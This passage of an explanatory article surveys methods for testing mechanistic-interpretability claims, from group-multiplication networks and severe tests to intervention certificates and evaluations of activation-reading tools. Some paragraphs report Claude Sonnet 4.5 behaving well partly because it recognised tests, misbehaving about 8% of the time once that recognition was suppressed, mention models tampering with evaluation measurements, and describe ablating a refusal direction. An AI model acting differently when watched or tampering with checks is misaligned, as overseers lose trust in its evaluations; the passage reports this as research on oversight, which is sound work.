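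The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. In 55 networks, inspection found no departure from the ρ-set account, and the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The other 45 contributed essentially nothing to the overall average, since 0.55 × 91.7% is already 50.4%. In some of those 45, the neurons did not all measure along the same direction, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. So the method also showed where the researchers' own account failed, although those networks still had both of the properties found earlier.

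The 0% accuracy guarantee for the coset account is weaker evidence than the high guarantees for the ρ-set account. Stander and colleagues had not specified which values a neuron gives to different cosets, so the program had to assume the worst-case values. Wu and colleagues proved that a coset mechanism with some extra conditions would be perfectly accurate, but the real networks did not closely meet those conditions. They also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The network may still use cosets, but the published coset account was too incomplete for this method to guarantee the network's accuracy.

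A high guarantee is harder to dismiss, because the program has to show from the weights that the real network's scores stay close to those of the idealised one. A network with a very different mechanism would be unlikely to pass this check by accident, even if it gave the same answers.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has strengthened parts of both accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", sets that act like cosets even when the group has no suitable subgroups. If so, addition modulo 53 is a less clean control than it seemed, because networks trained on it may do something like checking cosets. This would support a looser version of the coset account, but the interventions still couldn't show that a network uses true cosets.

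On the representation side, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). Training also reduces the neuron's weights to the simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proved that two-layer networks learn to multiply a sequence of elements one irreducible representation at a time.

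The theorem of He and colleagues applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, train on the whole multiplication table and minimise a simplified loss. It does not show that the neurons' inputs are constant on cosets. That property may depend on ReLU, in which case the representation account would hold more widely than the coset account.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the representation matters during training. They calculated in advance which 16 of the 120 dimensions of the embedding space belong to a suitable representation of S₅, and confined the embeddings to those dimensions. With this restriction, the median network reached 95% accuracy on new pairs at step 150 instead of 64,050. Networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace couldn't even learn the training pairs.

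This is strong evidence that the network needs the representation, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices, because ρ-set neurons lie in the same 16 dimensions. The coset controls support the same conclusion. A coset basis that covered only part of the representation never led to generalisation, while the full coset construction, which contains all of it, led to generalisation as quickly as the representation itself.

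In the same study, the networks' scores already had a component that followed the structure of the group at step 10,000, when accuracy on new pairs was still at chance. About 96% of that component came from the sign representation, which only distinguishes even products from odd ones. Knowing this still leaves 60 possible answers, so it could hardly improve accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the networks had only memorised answers.

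*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as one between two partly correct studies whose methods made them hard to compare. Both studies were partly correct, but the experimental set-up did not make them hard to compare, since Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier team's. The teams differed mainly in what they looked for inside the neurons, and the earlier team had even seen the coset clusters but did not know how to interpret them.

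## Evidence for the mechanism itself

Both accounts of the group networks predicted high accuracy on new pairs, so that accuracy couldn't help anyone choose between them. To favour one mechanism over its untested alternatives, a researcher has to find a prediction on which they differ.

### A sentence that a phrase table gets wrong

After word counting failed as an explanation, the film-review classifier could still have been using either a reversing head or a table of two-word phrases. In the sentence "This is not a film I would call good", a reversing head can attend from "good" back to "not", although five words separate them, and flip the sentiment. The table's entry for "not good" doesn't apply because the two words are not adjacent, so a network that relied on the table would detect only the positive word "good" and classify the review as favourable.

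This sentence doesn't eliminate every rival. A word counter that scores "not" as −2 also gets it right, with a total of −1. The researcher can catch that counter by replacing "good" with "dull":

| Sentence | Reversing head | Two-word table | Counter with "not" at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... not a film I would call good" | Unfavourable | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| "... not a film I would call dull" | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

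Of these three mechanisms, only the reversing head gets both sentences right. Suppose the researcher writes many such pairs and predicts, before running them, that the network will classify nearly all of them correctly. The probability of this result might be 0.8 if there is a reversing head (it isn't higher because the head might look back only one word), 0.02 if the network uses the two-word table, and 0.3 on average under the alternatives nobody has named.

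| Hypothesis | Before the test | Probability of the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing head | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two-word table | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

This result raises the odds of the head against the table from 2.5:1 to 100:1. The failure of word counting did not change the odds of the head against its untested alternatives, but this result raises them from 1.5:1 to about 9:1. The test could also have counted against the head, whose probability would have fallen to about 0.26 if the network had got these sentences wrong.

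One remaining alternative is a table of word pairs in which the two words may be far apart, such as "not ... good" and "not ... dull". Elhage and colleagues found similar tables in one-layer transformers. The researcher can test for such a table with sentiment words that never followed a negation in the training reviews, since it would have no entries for them.

The researcher has to look inside the layer to find where the reversal happens. The network could give the same verdicts on all these sentences whether the head reverses the sentiment or only carries "not" to the position of "good" and the MLP does the reversing. If the head does the reversing, the residual stream at "good" should already carry a negative sentiment before the MLP acts.

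*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. A translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish, and one neuron is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest bias. More data of the same kind would fit both interpretations equally well, so the researcher needs sentences about men who are not doctors, or doctors who are not men.

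### Severe tests

These examples all fit the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

The word-count comparison is a severe test of the weak conclusion that the network does more than count words, because in the earlier calculation a pure word counter would have produced the observed gap only 5% of the time. It is not a severe test of the reversing-head explanation. If the network had used one of the untested alternatives, the word count would still have failed 90% of the time, and the researcher would have drawn the same conclusion. The test on long sentences is severe for the two-word table, which would pass only 2% of the time, but less severe for the unnamed alternatives, which would pass 30% of the time.

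Mayo's approach doesn't require a prior probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. But the researcher still needs some idea of what the test would show if one of those explanations were true, which is usually harder than assigning the prior. Severity also doesn't measure how probable a hypothesis is. If a hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and passes a test with probability 0.8 when true and 0.02 when false, a pass raises its probability only to 0.29.

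### Thresholds fixed in advance

Deciding beforehand what will count as a pass makes a disappointing result harder to reinterpret, but it doesn't make the test severe. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows this unusually openly. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to follow nested brackets of three kinds, and fixed four numerical thresholds before analysing it. The explanation being tested was a version of the network's own weights with a role assigned to each part.

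That version passed three of the four tests, but it could hardly have failed them:

- Its weights had to match the network's, because they were the network's weights.
- Its predictions of what patching and ablation would do had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99. McCann made these predictions with a method that mathematically must give the measured effect, apart from small numerical errors. This guaranteed a pass on two tests.

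The remaining test compared the network's outputs with those of an exact bracket-matching algorithm. The network failed this test because the discrepancy was 1.74 times the limit.

The same thresholds became informative when McCann used one network to predict the effects of interventions on others trained from different random starts. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led McCann to propose that the networks hold much the same information in rotated coordinates. If so, a single rotation should allow a sparse autoencoder trained on one network to reconstruct another network's activations. This prediction could have failed, but the autoencoder reconstructed them almost as well as those of the original network.

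Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform so that checking continues after publication. Anyone could add replications, negative results and criticisms to a claim, and the platform would record the experiments and assumptions that each claim depends on. A reader who thought of the phrase table could then attach it to the claim about the reversing head, and later readers would know that nobody had tested that possibility. They also warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, as McCann's three passes illustrate.

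### The distance to the nearest rival

How many trials does it take to establish a claim about a mechanism? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, answer this with a quantity they call D*. They start from a list of the interventions and recordings that an experimenter is allowed to make. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. D* measures how easily the allowed experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false:

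D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is a mechanism that would falsify the claim, wₐ is the share of trials given to experiment a, and Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of experiment a's results under θ. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′, on a natural-logarithm scale. Taking the minimum selects the falsifying mechanism hardest to tell apart from the real one, and taking the maximum means the experimenter divides the trials in the best possible way.

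If D* is zero, a valid certificate can assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials the experimenter runs. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.00 / 0.01, or about 300 trials. Reducing α to 0.01 raises the minimum to about 460, while reducing D* to 0.001 raises it to about 3,000.

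In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. They tested the claim that replacing the activations of some set of at most three units would produce the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. When the best set succeeded 94% of the time, certifying the claim required at least 293 interventions, and the certificate needed a median of 1,280. When the best set succeeded 92% of the time, the minimum was 1,260 and the certificate needed 5,810. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold therefore increased both numbers by a factor of between four and five.

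Suppose researchers can test the film-review classifier only on two-word phrases that a phrase table would contain. The table and the reversing head then give identical results, so D* is zero, and a million reviews would be no better than a hundred. Adding the long sentences separates the head from the two-word table. But D* depends on the *nearest* falsifying mechanism, so a table with entries for widely separated words would keep D* at zero until the researchers also added words that had never followed a negation. Researchers can't calculate D* for a claim like "a reversing head produces the effect" unless they can describe every mechanism that would make it false.

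He and colleagues built an extreme case of two mechanisms with identical behaviour. In one network, four noisy units feed back into each other, while in the other the units form a chain. Setting the input and reading the output two steps later gives the same distribution of results for both, so D* is zero. Recording one internal unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four. But in a five-unit network with two hidden units, even very long recordings of the other three revealed only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Setting one hidden unit directly a single time provided information that the recordings could not.

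### One witness, or every smaller circuit

He and colleagues applied the method to circuits in language models. They used pairs of prompts with different answers, such as two name-completion sentences that differ only in which name is repeated. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then gave the other prompt's answer in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

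A single example, called a witness, proves the existential claim that some set of at most three heads is sufficient. The claim that no set of fewer than three heads is sufficient is universal, so the researcher has to show that every individual head and every pair of heads is insufficient.

Some of these claims can require far more interventions to establish than others. In a Qwen2.5 model with 336 attention heads, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough for recalling a country's capital. They needed 800 to rule out each head on its own and 114,148 to rule out all 56,280 pairs. Together, these certificates established that the smallest sufficient set has exactly three heads.

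If a researcher searches for a witness by trying many sets on the same prompts and reporting the best, that set may have scored well by luck. In tests on six small GPT-2-type models, He and colleagues used false claims whose threshold was half a percentage point above what any set could reach. The usual method, which reads the score off a batch of prompts, accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificate accepted none of them in 3,600 attempts.

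### What the certificates cover

In the main study, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 existential claims they tested on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They also certified all 118 universal claims they tested. Before each existential test, they registered the claim, the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of interventions, and 89% of the certificates fell within that range.

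He and colleagues first estimated the success rates of promising sets in a pilot study, then registered claims that the pilot suggested were true, so the 220 successes don't mean that researchers' hypotheses about mechanisms are nearly always right. The error level of 5% applies to each claim separately, so if all 223 had been false, about 11 could have passed by chance. Few claims are likely to have passed this way, because every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

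The guarantee doesn't depend on what the rest of the model computes, but it applies only to sets of attention heads whose outputs are swapped at the last token, on prompts of the kind tested. It doesn't cover MLPs or earlier tokens. It also doesn't specify what the heads compute, so the same guarantee could hold for a reversing head and for a head that only passed "not" on to a phrase table.

"Sufficient" also has a special meaning here, which is that the heads can switch the model's answer while everything else runs normally. Three heads were sufficient in this sense for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the same task, because those 26 heads have to produce the right answer with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages.

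He and colleagues also certified claims about refusal. In five models, removing one direction from the residual stream cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This took only 120 to 200 interventions per model. The result is strong evidence that refusals depend on that direction under this intervention, but another direction might pass the same test, and the certificate does not show how the model detects a harmful request.

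### Simplicity and other virtues

When two explanations fit all the available evidence, researchers may want to choose between them by their general qualities. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list such qualities, drawn from the philosophy of science. They call them virtues because they think each one makes an explanation more likely to be true. They consider fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between valid explanations.

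A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they formulated it, so the long film-review sentences are a direct test of fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose a researcher rescues the phrase table by adding a new entry each time it fails. If an entry raises the logarithm by 3 but adds 5 units of complexity, the total falls by 2 and the rescue isn't worthwhile. If each new entry cost only 1 unit, the total would keep rising, and the original table would count as easy to vary.

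The result depends on how complexity is measured, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how to measure simplicity in interpretability is still an open question. They discuss using the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can give different results, since a phrase table might count as a single entity but have a very long description.

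Even if researchers agreed on a measure of simplicity, they would still need to know whether training favours simple mechanisms. This may depend on when training stops, since the networks that learned to multiply group elements relied on memorised answers for tens of thousands of steps before they generalised. Simplicity can justify a higher prior for the reversing head, but the long sentences are better evidence about what this network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in the proved accuracy bounds that researchers used on the group networks, because that method favours a simple explanation only if it also supports a strong guarantee.

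### Success on practical tasks

Buck Shlegeris later gave up on trying to produce faithful explanations. He still thought the causal scrubbing score was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone had explained. But he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, or that interpretability research could. His advice to researchers who use a model's internals was to measure performance on practical tasks instead, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge it. One reply was that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on very small models, where an explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic had held up.

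Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda debated the question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model may need to account for about 99% of its performance. He roughly estimated that GPT-4 would fall to the level of GPT-3.5 if it lost just over 2% of its performance, measured relative to a very simple text predictor. An explanation that covered 90% might therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than earlier models. Nanda replied that explaining an important part of a behaviour can be enough, and that much of the difference between the models probably comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. He added that ablations push a model into unusual states, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance.

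They disagreed less about the value of practical tests. One suggestion was to explain a model's refusals well enough to write innocent-looking prompts that it would refuse. This would also be a fairly severe test of the explanation, since someone with a wrong explanation would probably write prompts that the model answered. Greenblatt wanted any such success compared with the results of simpler methods, including experimenting with prompts.

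Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. It learned more from testing practical predictions, such as the prediction that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false.

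The team's main example of success involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This helped people evaluate the model without a full account of how it recognises a test.

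Critics reply that a method can work for reasons its users don't understand. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), compares using such methods to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears, without knowing when it might return. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a tool for describing a model's thoughts in words might report that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activations contain no such thing. The essay accepts that practical work can be valuable but asks researchers to be clear about whether they are aiming for understanding or for a better score.

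How much a practical success supports a mechanism depends on the task. Removing any of Makou and colleagues' circuits stops a model from copying words, so success at that task can't show which circuit is the right description. Fooling the film-review classifier is more informative, because the reversing head and the phrase table make different mistakes.

### A shortcut that the tools did not defeat

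A practical test also needs a fair comparison with simpler methods. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations and found that none of them beat simply reading the transcript.

A system called CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

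In the main test, another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to estimate the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. It always received the transcript. In some runs it could also make five calls to one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder;
- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

Each of these tools had helped in earlier tests on specially trained models, but none improved the predictions here. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

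Here the shortcut is to use the transcript alone. An agent that does this can predict as well as an agent with a tool, so there is no improvement from the tool to explain. If researchers had tested only the agent with the tool, they might have credited its correct predictions to what the tool revealed about the model's internals.

This doesn't show that the tools' readings were false. In the Gemma case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent identify the misleading names. In other cases, the tools' output omitted the relevant information or misled the agent. Karvonen and colleagues found that the output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already find in the transcript, but almost never described one as causing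 the other.

The test is also a limited guide to other uses, because most of the behaviours were fairly simple and anyone able to run the model could have found the answer by trying the edit. Anthropic's published safety assessments use such tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may do better there, but they don't find it encouraging that the tools added nothing on simpler cases. They advise treating causal claims based on these readings as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that safety assessments distinguish between what a reader could learn from the transcript and what only the tool revealed.
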